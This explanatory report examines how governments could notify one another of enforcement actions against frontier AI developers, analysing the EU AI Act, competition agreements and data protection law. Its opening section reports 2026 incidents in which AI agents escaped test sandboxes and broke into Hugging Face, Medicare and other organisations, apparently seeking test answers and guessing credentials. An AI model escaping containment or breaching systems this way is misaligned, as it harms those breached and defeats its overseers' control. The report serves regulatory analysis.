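# How governments notify one another of enforcement actions against frontier AI developers

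## What an enforcement notification is, and the 2026 cases that call for one

An enforcement notification is a message from an authority in one country telling its counterpart in another that it is taking a formal step to apply the law to a company. Competition authorities have exchanged such messages for decades under agreements like the 1991 one between the European Communities and the United States. The EU and the United Kingdom signed another in February 2026. AI law has no known equivalent. This gap matters most for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms build into their products. There are only a handful of these companies, so governments that regulate AI tend to deal with the same ones. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, both Californian, were answering questions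 from the European Commission while a US agency looked into their safety practices and Australia dealt with a case of its own.

### The incidents and inquiries of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that software allows to take a series of actions on a computer by itself.) Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, called it the first reported case of an autonomous agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), the agents escaped a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to their test. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* puts the number of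 agents at several hundred, though early reports described only one.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, because a misconfiguration had left internet access in test environments that were supposed to have none. The mistake happened at Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, and the models got in by fairly simple means such as weak passwords, according to KultureGeek. On 18 September, Google reported that a Gemini model had similarly entered the systems of three companies during a test, after finding information online and guessing credentials (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

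Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, citing Reuters, reports that Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about their incidents before making them public. But Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI never filed the report the EU's AI Act required about an earlier escape, in May, when its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public repository of software packages.

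The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Sources disagree about when it first used them. Mondaq gives 29 August, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. The later date can't be right for the first batch, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received information requests. Mätzler was also well placed to know, as a lawyer whose firm represents providers before the AI Office, so this report uses 24 August.

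According to Mondaq, those first requests came in two sets. One went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, independent external evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had stayed out of the AI Office's informal talks. Neither set was specifically about the summer's break-ins.

The questions about the break-ins followed in October. On 9 October the European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel, the independent experts who advise the AI Office, to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Five days later Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's (2026) summary of that report in *'AI must remain under human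 direction'*, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found them insufficient. Constantin's outlet had not independently verified the report. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek, the only source for that date.

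In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that people familiar with the matter expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or in January if the decision slipped. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Much of the press had called this an "investigation" since October, which is fair in the ordinary sense of the word, but the Commission had not announced a formal proceeding.

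In the United States, a senior official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive practices towards consumers, confirmed a broad inquiry into AI safety practices at the same two companies. The Washington Post reported this on 30 September, and Xinhua's *U.S. regulator launches broad investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI over AI safety* (2026) notes that the FTC has not disclosed the inquiry's scope.

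The Australian case concerns Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The access took place on 18 June. OpenAI was aware of it in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, twelve weeks after it took place. A hearing followed on 6 October.

None of the accounts cited here mentions a message between any of the Commission, the FTC and Canberra. This is weak evidence that they kept silent, because authorities rarely publish such messages and reporters may never have asked. The public record does contain companies reporting to governments and some diplomacy. According to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in November that Brussels was raising AI incidents through the G7, the G20 and the UN because events like the Hugging Face hack are often international and likely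 to recur. Such talks might one day produce a commitment to notify, but they don't inform a particular authority that a particular company is under inquiry.

### How a notification differs from other messages

An enforcement action is any formal step an authority takes to apply the law to a company, from a request for information to an order or a fine. In this report, the notifying authority is the one that sends an enforcement notification, and the receiving authority is the one that gets it. In the AI Act, however, "notifying authority" means a national body that approves and monitors the organisations that certify high-risk AI systems.

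An enforcement notification is easy to confuse with an incident report, a request for assistance or a consultation. The Hugging Face case can illustrate the differences. OpenAI's briefing to the Commission on the break-in was an incident report, which a developer sends to a government about a serious safety or security event involving its model. If the Commission then opened proceedings and told the FTC, that would be an enforcement notification. If it also asked the FTC for help obtaining documents in California, that would be a request for assistance. If officials from both sides met to work out whether their orders to OpenAI might clash, that would be a consultation.

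An incident report comes from the company, so its contents depend on what the company knows and chooses to tell, and the RubyGems episode shows that the company may not send one at all. A notification comes from an authority that has decided to act. It is the easiest of the four for governments to exchange because it requires no response. The receiving authority can file it or ask for a consultation. A request for assistance requires the receiving authority to have the legal power to do what the sender wants, and a consultation requires both parties to have time for it.

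Without a notice, a government can first learn of another's decision when that decision affects its own work. According to the AFP report *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*, published by Boursorama, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, needed months of negotiation before it could test Mythos, an Anthropic model whose distribution abroad the US government had sharply restricted. A European official told AFP that the same thing could happen again. If European officials did not already know about the restriction, a notice could have let them start negotiating sooner, though it would not have lifted the restriction.

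Lawyers usually explain the purpose of notification through comity, the courtesy that states show towards one another's laws and official acts without any strict obligation. Negative comity means that an authority considers another government's important interests when it enforces its own law. For example, before ordering a model off the EU market, the Commission could consider how the order would affect a foreign government that relied on the model. Positive comity means that one government asks another to act, under the other's law, against conduct that harms the requesting country. Australia could ask the FTC, for example, to use US consumer law against testing practices in California that had put Australian systems at risk.

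Negative comity depends heavily on notification, since a government can hardly speak up for its interests in a case it has never heard of.

### The AI Office's ladder of powers

What the EU would have to tell its counterparts depends on what the AI Office can do. The Commission's formal powers over providers of general-purpose AI models escalate roughly in stages, and in early December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were at the first stage.

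| Step | AI Act | What the Commission can do | OpenAI and Anthropic, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Article 91 | Ask for the documentation a provider must keep, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance | Sent; replies under assessment |
| Evaluation | Article 92 | Require access to the model and test it, itself or through independent experts | None reported |
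| Corrective measures or market restriction | Article 93 | Require the provider to reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None reported |
| Fine | Article 101 | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Proceedings expected in December or January, according to Bloomberg |

The AI Office regards technical compliance dialogues with providers as its "first tool of choice" and may use its formal powers where those dialogues fall short, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Such a dialogue is not an enforcement action. The two companies' cases became enforcement actions in October, when the AI Office decided that voluntary documents were not enough and sent formal questions.

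The European Commission's *Article 91* requires a request for information to state its legal basis and purpose, specify what the provider must supply and by when, and indicate the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The August letters were titled "Simple request for information". Providers of general-purpose models must answer such requests, because Article 91 states that they "shall supply the information requested", and Mondaq lists ignoring a request among the grounds for a fine under Article 101. Mondaq explains that a company may decline to answer a simple request about AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly.

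Evaluations involve much deeper access to a company. Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, the Commission can demand access through a programming interface, the kind of internal access the provider's own staff have, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever has them run it. It may also tell the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. The access has to be proportionate to the aims of the evaluation, so an evaluation would not necessarily involve the weights.

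Companies may come to worry most about market restrictions. Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the software company Veeam, told Help Net Security that he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system until its provider could prove compliance might hurt more than a one-off penalty. This is one vendor's forecast, based on how enforcement of earlier EU data protection and cybersecurity laws began. If he is right, the EU actions with the largest effects abroad will be orders about whether a model stays available.

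Under the European Commission's implementing act, "proceedings" are specifically the procedure that may end in a fine. The Commission can request information, evaluate a model or demand corrective measures without opening them. In urgent cases, it can also impose interim measures before opening proceedings, on prima facie evidence of a breach, in particular to keep a model from reaching the market. If this reading is right, the formal step that Bloomberg expects would begin the procedure that may end in a fine, but no other enforcement measure would depend on it.

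Once proceedings are open, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings before it can impose a fine. The company then has at least 21 days to reply in writing. It can ask to see the file only after the Commission has sent the findings. If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the case by a formal decision. It can reopen the case later, for instance if the company supplied misleading information or broke commitments that the Commission had made binding under Article 93, or if the model's systemic risks changed significantly.

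### Whether the AI Act covers internal testing

The break-ins at Hugging Face and at the three organisations happened during tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to testing. The Act exempts research activities, and Constantin reports that some lawyers conclude this puts testing outside the law. Four members of the European Parliament took the same view in a September statement that AFP quoted in Boursorama. They said the law covers neither research and development nor testing, and so leaves Europeans exposed to dangerous experiments. The Act is also "product legislation", as Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares. It is built on concepts such as placing on the market and putting into service, and a model that nobody can buy or use yet is not obviously a product.

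One of the four was Brando Benifei, who knows the text of the Act because he led the Parliament's negotiations on it. He and his colleagues were also campaigning for new legislation, which gave them a reason to describe the gap as wide. Speaking to Soares the same month, Benifei sounded more confident about the existing powers. He said that the AI Office could obtain access to models, run evaluations and recall dangerous models "placed on the EU market", and the difficulty lies in that last condition.

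The Commission says the Act does apply, but its representatives have given different reasons. It told Soares that providers' duties to assess and reduce systemic risks run "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of the large pre-training run to retirement. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* was more cautious, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase, but that they would apply if a model got out of its test environment and affected the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told AFP that the law can apply from the test phase onwards if a loss of control has consequences for the EU's internal market, such as cyberattacks.

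Under the lifecycle reading, a provider that tests a powerful model carelessly is in breach even if nothing escapes, while under the official's reading there is nothing to enforce until a model has escaped and done something that affects the EU. The second reading would explain why the Commission asked both companies whether the incidents had affected organisations based in the EU. Whether any of the three organisations in Anthropic's incidents is based there could decide whether there is a case.

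People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that it could also treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks that arise from developing them, and to report serious incidents. This seems the most promising argument because it concerns the company's conduct, so the Commission would have less need to show that the tested model was itself a product on sale. OpenAI and Anthropic could still answer that Article 55 applies to each model separately, and that an unreleased model doesn't yet carry any duties. That answer would be much weaker for a model already on the EU market when the company tested it.

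Even if the Commission wins the argument about scope, its strongest tool, withdrawing a model from the market, would do little in these cases if the model was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin also pointed out to Soares that a provider can say it has shut one model down and moved to another. He would rather have regulators check whether companies are keeping their promises under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code, which commits them to reassess risks after serious incidents. Pandit also suggested that regulators specify which safeguards they could require, such as cutting a model off from the internet until the provider has fixed the problem.

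No court has settled any of this, because the Commission has not yet taken a decision against either company that the company could challenge. If the Commission notified the FTC of proceedings now, it would have to name a legal basis that the companies may well contest, and the FTC would need to know which of the Commission's readings the case relied on.

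## Finding the agreement or law that covers the case

An AI Office official who wants to tell the FTC about a case against OpenAI has to find out whether any agreement or law requires notification and, if none does, whether any law allows it. No known agreement or law requires it for cases under AI law. The existing duties to notify come from competition law and apply to a frontier AI developer as they do to any other company, for instance when it buys a rival. They don't apply to a case about unsafe testing.

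The official also has to distinguish the news that an authority is acting from the confidential material in its file. An authority can normally point a foreign counterpart to a step it has published without any special legal basis, but it needs one to pass on documents that a company supplied under the AI Act.

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Duty or permission | What it covers | Does it reach frontier AI developers? | Status |
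|---|---|---|---|---|
| EC–US agreement, 1991 | Duty to notify | EU and US federal competition law | Only in competition cases | In force |
| EU–UK agreement, 2026 | Duty to notify | EU and UK competition law | Only in competition cases | Awaiting ratification at the last report, in November |
| EU agreements with Canada, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland | Rules for cooperation between authorities | Competition law | Only in competition cases | In place |
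| AI Act, Article 78(5) | Permission, if a confidentiality arrangement exists | Confidential information held under the AI Act | Yes | In the Act; no arrangement confirmed |
| GDPR, Article 50 | Possibly a duty; most authorities read it narrowly | Personal data | When the case concerns personal data | In force |
| Convention 108 | General duty of mutual assistance | Personal data | When the case concerns personal data | In force; the modernised version is not |
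| EU–US Data Privacy Framework | FTC commitments to cooperate | Data transfers to US companies that have signed up | Only companies that have signed up | In operation |
| US SAFE WEB Act | Permission for the FTC to help foreign agencies | Practices similar to those the FTC polices | Possibly | In force |
| Memoranda between AI institutes | No duty to notify | Research, testing and information on risks | Their models, but not enforcement | Active |
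| US–China AI-incident channel | No known duty to notify | AI incidents | Possibly, after an incident | Announced in September |

### The competition agreements

The 1991 agreement took effect when the two sides signed it on 23 September of that year. The US Department of Justice's *Agreement Between The Government Of The United States Of America* obliges each party to notify the other when its competition authorities become aware that their enforcement may affect the other's important interests. It defines "competition law" as a specific list of laws, which on the US side includes the main antitrust statutes, the Sherman and Clayton Acts, and the Federal Trade Commission Act "except as these sections relate to consumer protection functions".

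That exception probably excludes the FTC's current inquiry from the agreement. An inquiry into AI safety practices appears to be a consumer protection matter, although the FTC hasn't disclosed its scope, and the agreement would cover it if it had a competition element. The European Commission counts as a competition authority only for its responsibilities under competition law. It might therefore have to notify US authorities if it reviewed a merger involving OpenAI, but it would not have to notify them of an AI Act case against the same company.

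The agreement that the EU and the UK signed on 25 February 2026 puts the duty to notify on the competition authorities themselves. Under the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2026), an authority that considers its enforcement likely to affect the other side's important interests "shall notify" its counterparts. But under Article 12, nothing in the agreement requires an authority to act against its existing domestic law, and Article 14 excludes the agreement from the dispute settlement system of the wider EU–UK trade treaty. If the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) failed to send a notice, the Commission could complain and raise the matter at the next review, but it could not take the matter to a tribunal.

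Under the agreement, coordinating investigations and sharing documents are voluntary, but an authority must notify the other side once it thinks that side's interests are affected. Its discretion over notification is limited to making that judgment. Mayer Brown's *Formalising The Familiar* (2026), a law firm's briefing for businesses, overstates this discretion when it describes cooperation as voluntary, with each authority keeping full discretion, though it acknowledges the duty to notify elsewhere.

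The agreement's exclusions also make it hard to argue that it covers the AI Act. White & Case's *Bridging the Channel* points out that the agreement leaves out the EU's Digital Markets Act, the UK's equivalent rules for large technology platforms, the EU's regulation on foreign subsidies, and the national competition laws of EU member states. Digital markets rules are much closer to competition law than the AI Act is, and the same officials often work on both digital markets and competition, yet the negotiators still left those rules out. White & Case expects the authorities to keep cooperating informally on technology cases.

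The agreement had not been ratified at the last report. The EU side needs a Council decision and the European Parliament's consent, and the UK has its own procedure. The text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 19 October, according to InfoEUROPA's *Acuerdo entre la Unión Europea y Gran Bretaña normas de competencia* (2026), but publication doesn't bring it into force. It takes effect on the first day of the second month after the month in which the last side confirms its approval. On 9 November, Mayer Brown described those confirmations as still to come and cited a CMA plan in which they were expected in 2026. If the last confirmation was still missing on that date, the earliest possible start is 1 January 2027.

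The EU has similar agreements with Canada (1999), Japan (2003), South Korea (2009) and Switzerland (2013), according to Anews' *EU, UK sign landmark competition cooperation agreement* (2026). These also concern competition authorities, so they are no more useful to a Canadian or Japanese official with an AI case than the 1991 agreement is to an American one.

Export controls also fall outside these arrangements. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued a directive blocking non-US citizens' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study of frontier AI regulation. Few official acts that year had a greater effect on governments that wanted to use or test those models. ENISA, for example, had spent months negotiating over Mythos. No competition agreement required the US to warn anyone, because none includes export control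 law among the laws it covers.

### What Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect the confidential information they obtain under the Act. Article 78(5) allows them to exchange this information, where necessary, with regulators outside the EU if the Commission or the member states have concluded a confidentiality arrangement with those regulators that guarantees adequate protection.

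The paragraph doesn't require the Commission to tell anyone about a case, and a foreign regulator can't use it to demand anything. It also doesn't affect a notice that contains only public facts, since these are not confidential. It matters when the Commission wants to explain why it is acting, because the explanation will often depend on what the company said in its replies.

It is unconfirmed whether the Commission has concluded such an arrangement for AI, so a foreign regulator should ask the AI Office before relying on one. The two existing competition agreements don't appear to be substitutes, because their confidentiality rules protect information shared under the agreements themselves, which means in competition cases. A memorandum with an AI testing institute might not qualify either, because the paragraph refers to regulatory authorities and a testing institute may not be one.

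### Data protection and consumer protection

A case about how a developer collected or leaked personal data can fall under data protection law, where the instruments are more numerous but looser. The best survey is Kastlová's *Report on international data protection enforcement cooperation* (2025), written for the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. The report draws on questionnaire replies from 18 authorities in Europe and elsewhere.

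Article 50 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, comes closest to a general duty. Under it, authorities "shall take appropriate steps" to provide international mutual assistance, including notification. Kastlová concludes that the article clearly enables cooperation, but is uncertain whether it requires any without a further agreement. Most of the authorities she surveyed read it narrowly, and many consider an extra arrangement necessary or at least useful. The French authority can share information it holds with a foreign counterpart only under a binding international agreement that the French foreign ministry has concluded. None of the surveyed authorities reported having a binding bilateral agreement.

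Convention 108, a Council of Europe treaty on personal data, requires its parties to assist one another, but the requirement is worded generally, and each country must first put it into its own law. A modernised version with more detailed rules on cooperation needs 38 ratifications to take effect and had 33 when Kastlová wrote.

Although the authorities have had a legal basis for cooperation for years, half of them reported at most one instance of formal enforcement cooperation with an authority outside the European Economic Area in the previous five years. Some had too few staff, and others ran into rules on confidentiality or reciprocity. An AI agreement may therefore not lead quickly to regular notices.

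The EU-US Data Privacy Framework governs transfers of personal data from the EU to American companies that have signed up to it. The FTC has promised to prioritize referrals from European authorities and to cooperate with them on enforcement. This promise helps only if the company has signed up, and only for data the framework covers.

The US SAFE WEB Act may be more useful for AI because it isn't limited to personal data. It allows the FTC to share information with a foreign agency, and to investigate on its behalf, when that agency is enforcing a law against practices "substantially similar" to those the FTC polices. The FTC also considers whether the other country would provide similar help in return, what the public interest requires, and whether the practice could harm a significant number of people. A Commission case about a developer that misled the public about its safety testing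 would have a reasonable chance of qualifying, because the FTC pursues deceptive claims. A case about a developer that failed to file an incident report would be less likely to qualify, because US consumer law has no obvious equivalent requirement.

Consumer protection authorities rely mainly on a voluntary network, the International Consumer Protection and Enforcement Network. Its secure platform, econsumer.gov, lets regulators share complaints and investigative information with the contributor's consent. Kastlová recommends a similar platform for data protection that includes routine notifications. AI regulators could adopt the idea too, but a system designed for consumer complaints would probably need much stronger security to hold a frontier developer's test results.

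### Agreements between AI institutes, and the US–China channel

Governments have made several agreements specifically about frontier AI. On 25 May 2026 the UK announced a memorandum of understanding between its AI Security Institute and the Australian AI Safety Institute. According to Hunton (2026), the two institutes will share information on emerging capabilities and risks, exchange research, develop good practice in testing, work on cyber security, and probably exchange staff. Hunton's summary doesn't mention enforcement.

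The UK made similar agreements with two other countries in the autumn. The renewed partnership with Canada includes regular exchanges on capabilities and evaluation methods, according to a government statement that The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted as *Great Britain* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, from 12 November, commits the two governments only to "explore" potential areas, including sharing practice on security and testing.

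The partnership with Canada comes closest to providing for notice. It includes a commitment to better information-sharing, with "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". (The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, which share intelligence.) Officials could use such a channel to report an investigation, but the statement contains no instruction to do so. The channel would also connect security officials, who may have no contact with the regulator handling the case.

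For enforcement, this is the main weakness of the institute agreements. Suppose Australia took legal action over OpenAI's access to Medicare. The Australian institute could tell its UK counterpart what the agents had done and how to test for it. A British regulator with its own questions for OpenAI would hear about the case only if the UK institute passed the news on, and according to Hunton, the memorandum doesn't provide for that.

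The US–China channel, announced in September 2026, is for AI incidents. An enforcement action can come months after an incident, as the Commission's questions in October came after the July break-in at Hugging Face, and some enforcement actions follow no incident. If the two governments used the channel only for incidents, China could learn that an American model had escaped its test environment without learning that the FTC was investigating the model's developer. There is no public sign that either government has promised to report its legal actions.

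Even the exchange of information about incidents is patchy. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reports an assessment of 24 countries, led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh and based on public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and cross-border exchange of risk information was among the most evident gaps. The assessment didn't measure enforcement notifications, but a country with no routine for telling others about incidents such as an escaped model is unlikely to have one for enforcement actions such as fines.

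### Who speaks for the United States when a state acts

As of June 2026, the US had no federal law on frontier AI, according to CSIS. California, New York and Illinois had each passed a state law. A foreign government that wants to know about American enforcement may therefore need to hear from state governments as much as from the federal government.

If California took a frontier developer to court, no instrument in the table would make anyone responsible for notifying the European Commission. The 1991 agreement is between the Commission and the US federal government. The only American competition authorities it recognises are the FTC and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, and neither would have a duty under the agreement to tell the Commission about California's case.

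The federal government could forward California's notice as a courtesy, but its opposition to state AI laws makes this awkward. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the White House has asked Congress to override them. A federal official who forwarded the notice might have to add that the federal government considers the state's law invalid.

A US state agency can also deal directly with a foreign regulator. California's privacy agency has a declaration of cooperation with the French data protection authority. Kastlová describes it as essentially a high-level memorandum for sharing good practice and general information about legal doctrine, so it doesn't show that a state agency can hand over a case file. The US Constitution forbids states to enter into agreements with foreign powers without the consent of Congress, so a state would be wise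 to keep any such text non-binding.

In practice, a state authority can speak only about its own case, and nobody speaks for the United States as a whole. A foreign authority that wants both the FTC and California to know about its action against a Californian developer therefore has to send two notices. If the AI Office wanted to attach confidential information to a notice to a state agency, it would also have to consider whether that agency counts as a regulatory authority of a third country under Article 78(5).

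### Rewriting the EU–UK text for AI law

The EU–UK agreement is the most recent model, and a negotiator could reuse most of it. Article 3, on notification, and Article 5, on negative comity, refer to competition only through terms defined in Article 2, so both would work for AI law almost word for word if those definitions changed. The Annex lists the national authorities on the EU side.

| Provision | Current text | What AI law would need |
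|---|---|---|
| "Competition laws", EU (Article 2(1)(b)) | The EU treaty's competition rules and the merger regulation | The AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models: Chapter V, Articles 88 to 94 and Article 101, with their implementing acts |
| "Competition laws", UK (Article 2(1)(b)) | The Competition Act 1998, parts of the Enterprise Act 2002, and rules on disqualifying directors | A list of existing laws that apply to AI, or a new statute |
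| "Competition authorities", EU (Article 2(1)(a)) | The Commission and national competition authorities | The Commission, for general-purpose AI models |
| "Competition authorities", UK (Article 2(1)(a)) | The CMA | Whichever regulators enforce the laws on the UK's list |
| "Enforcement activities" (Article 2(1)(d)) | Any application of competition laws "by way of investigation or proceedings" | A list of the steps that count |
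| Annex | 27 national competition authorities | Nothing, or 27 national AI authorities if the agreement also covers AI systems |

The EU column is fairly easy to fill in. An agreement about frontier developers alone would involve only the Commission, so it could drop the Annex. An agreement that also covered high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, would have to include national authorities, and some member states have more than one.

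The UK has no counterpart to the AI Act to list. It could instead list laws that already apply to AI companies, such as those on data protection, online safety and consumer rights, along with the regulators that enforce them. The exchange would be lopsided, because the EU would have to send notices about how a developer assessed the risk of losing control of a model, while the UK would have to send them about privacy and consumer contracts. The EU might still accept this, because the UK is the country whose new AI laws it would most like to hear about early, and the current text already covers later amendments and replacements of the laws it lists.

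The definition of "enforcement activities" needs the most care. In competition law, "investigation or proceedings" covers nearly everything an authority does in a case, but the AI Act's implementing act reserves "proceedings" for the fining procedure. If the negotiators copied the competition wording, the two sides could disagree about whether they had to notify each other of a model evaluation or an order to restrict a model. They could avoid this by listing the steps that require notification, such as "any request for information, evaluation, request for measures or proceedings under the AI laws, addressed to a provider". This wording would exclude the AI Office's informal compliance dialogues, an exclusion many developers would insist on.

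Article 2(2) is worth keeping as it is. It treats a successor authority as if the agreement had named it, which is useful because governments keep creating and renaming institutions in this field.

Besides Article 2, Articles 6 and 7 would need new terms. Article 7 limits the use of shared information to competition cases unless the sending authority consents to another use, and Article 6 forbids passing it to any third-country authority that doesn't enforce competition law, such as a foreign AI regulator. The legal basis would also have to change, because the agreement rests on Article 361(4) of the trade treaty, which provides for a separate agreement on competition matters. The parties couldn't add AI at the scheduled review, which is about cooperation in applying "their competition laws". An AI version would probably be a new agreement, with its own approval by the Council and the European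 Parliament.

The older EC–US agreement is easier to extend. Its definition of competition law includes any other law that the parties "jointly agree in writing" to treat as one. On a literal reading, the EU and the US could add the AI Act, and restore the FTC's consumer protection functions, by an exchange of letters. The Commission would then become a notifying authority for AI cases without further change, because the agreement defines it by the laws it applies. A lawyer might object that the clause was meant for laws about competition and that calling the AI Act one is a fiction. The agreement would still not cover state enforcement, because it has no similar clause for adding authorities. The US government's hostility to AI regulation makes such letters unlikely for now, but if that changed, they would be the most direct way to create a binding duty to notify.

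### What an authority can do without an agreement

The simplest option is to send only public facts. In early December 2026, the Commission could have told the FTC that it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information and was assessing the replies, because its spokesperson had already confirmed this. It could not safely have added the expected date of formal proceedings, which the press had only from unnamed sources. Even such a limited notice gives the receiving authority official confirmation and a person to call.

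An authority can also share information with the company's consent. In competition cases, authorities often ask the company for a waiver that allows them to pass confidential information to a named counterpart. A waiver doesn't depend on an agreement between governments. Kastlová finds that waivers are widely used, particularly in merger investigations, and suggests that data protection authorities develop their own.

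Merging companies usually want to close a deal quickly, so they have a reason to sign waivers. A developer that faces a fine has less to gain. White & Case warns its clients that waivers make it harder to make different arguments to different authorities, which gives authorities a good reason to ask for them. OpenAI and Anthropic might agree if the alternative was to answer the same questions in several countries, and both gave the Commission documents voluntarily. But a waiver covers only information from the company that signs it. If Hugging Face had given the Commission its own records of the break-in, OpenAI couldn't consent to their release.

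Authorities can also make an arrangement for a single case. The British and Canadian data protection authorities did so when they jointly investigated the genetic testing company 23andMe in 2024 and 2025. They already had a general memorandum, and they added terms of reference for that case. They then gathered evidence together, issued a preliminary report and wrote jointly to the trustees in the company's bankruptcy. The AI Office could try something similar with a foreign regulator, but any arrangement for sharing confidential material would have to meet the conditions of Article 78(5). That paragraph does not appear to require a permanent arrangement, so one limited to a single investigation might be enough.

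Competition authorities have cooperated a good deal without a formal agreement. According to Mayer Brown, the CMA opened its investigation into a suspected fragrance cartel in March 2023 in consultation with the Commission and the American and Swiss authorities, about three years before there was an EU–UK agreement. The Commission and the CMA have also carried out surprise inspections on the same day. But their officials had worked together for decades and enforced very similar laws. The AI Office has had enforcement powers only since August 2026, and in most countries it isn't yet obvious whom it should contact.

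### Proposals for new bodies and agreements

Canada has made the most concrete proposal for a new institution. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September that a "technology stability board" would evaluate AI models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. The board would be patterned on the Financial Stability Board, an international group that monitors the financial system and makes recommendations. In November, several civil society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to back the idea, according to Uuk. By 3 December Solomon was calling the board urgent, but he didn't directly answer when reporters asked whether governments had agreed to set it up, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

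A board like this would mostly deal with models before release, while enforcement actions often come later and concern what a company did. Regulators who met there regularly would still learn whom to notify, and the board could recommend a standard notice. Members would not have to send one unless they made an additional commitment to do so.

Twenty countries, including Canada, Germany and South Africa, took a more general position at the UN in September. They asked governments to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Because that condition concerns what a model can do, the institution would have no reason to convene states if the Commission fined a developer over a model that had crossed no threshold. On the same day, President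 Trump told the UN that the US rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Without the US, the institution would lack the government of the country where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based.

The EU is pursuing a global pact of its own. It hopes that the Democrats' victory in both chambers of Congress in November will make agreement easier, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said that working with Congress was a chance to discuss global rules but would take time. Congress could pass a federal AI law, which would give the US something to notify other governments about. But it can't negotiate an agreement with the EU, because that is the job of the administration, which doesn't want one.

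An EU–UK arrangement looks more achievable. At their November summit, the two sides agreed to launch a Digital Partnership, which they intend to do early in 2027. techUK's *What does the EU-UK Summit Joint Statement mean for tech?* quotes the summit statement, which lists AI security and safety among the areas the partnership "could cover" but doesn't mention enforcement. The partnership would be a suitable place for a short paragraph in which the AI Office and the relevant UK regulators agree to tell one another about public steps against frontier developers. The paragraph probably wouldn't be binding, but it would give officials on both sides an agreed reason to send the first message.

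## Deciding which actions to notify

A duty to notify needs a trigger, the condition that determines which enforcement actions an authority must notify. Nearly all competition agreements base theirs on the other side's "important interests", a phrase from recommendations of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The agreements differ in how much discretion they leave to the official applying the trigger. The 1991 EC–US agreement also lists situations in which notice is normally due. The 2026 EU–UK agreement has no such list and relies on the judgement of the authority taking the action.

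### The 1991 list, applied to AI

Article II(1) of the 1991 agreement sets a general duty to notify the other side when enforcement "may affect" its important interests. Article II(2) lists five situations in which notice will "ordinarily" be appropriate.

| Situation in Article II(2) | What it could look like for a frontier developer |
|---|---|
| The action is relevant to the other side's own enforcement | The Commission questions OpenAI while the FTC has an inquiry into the same company |
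| The conduct, other than a merger, took place in significant part in the other side's territory | A developer ran an unsafe test in California |
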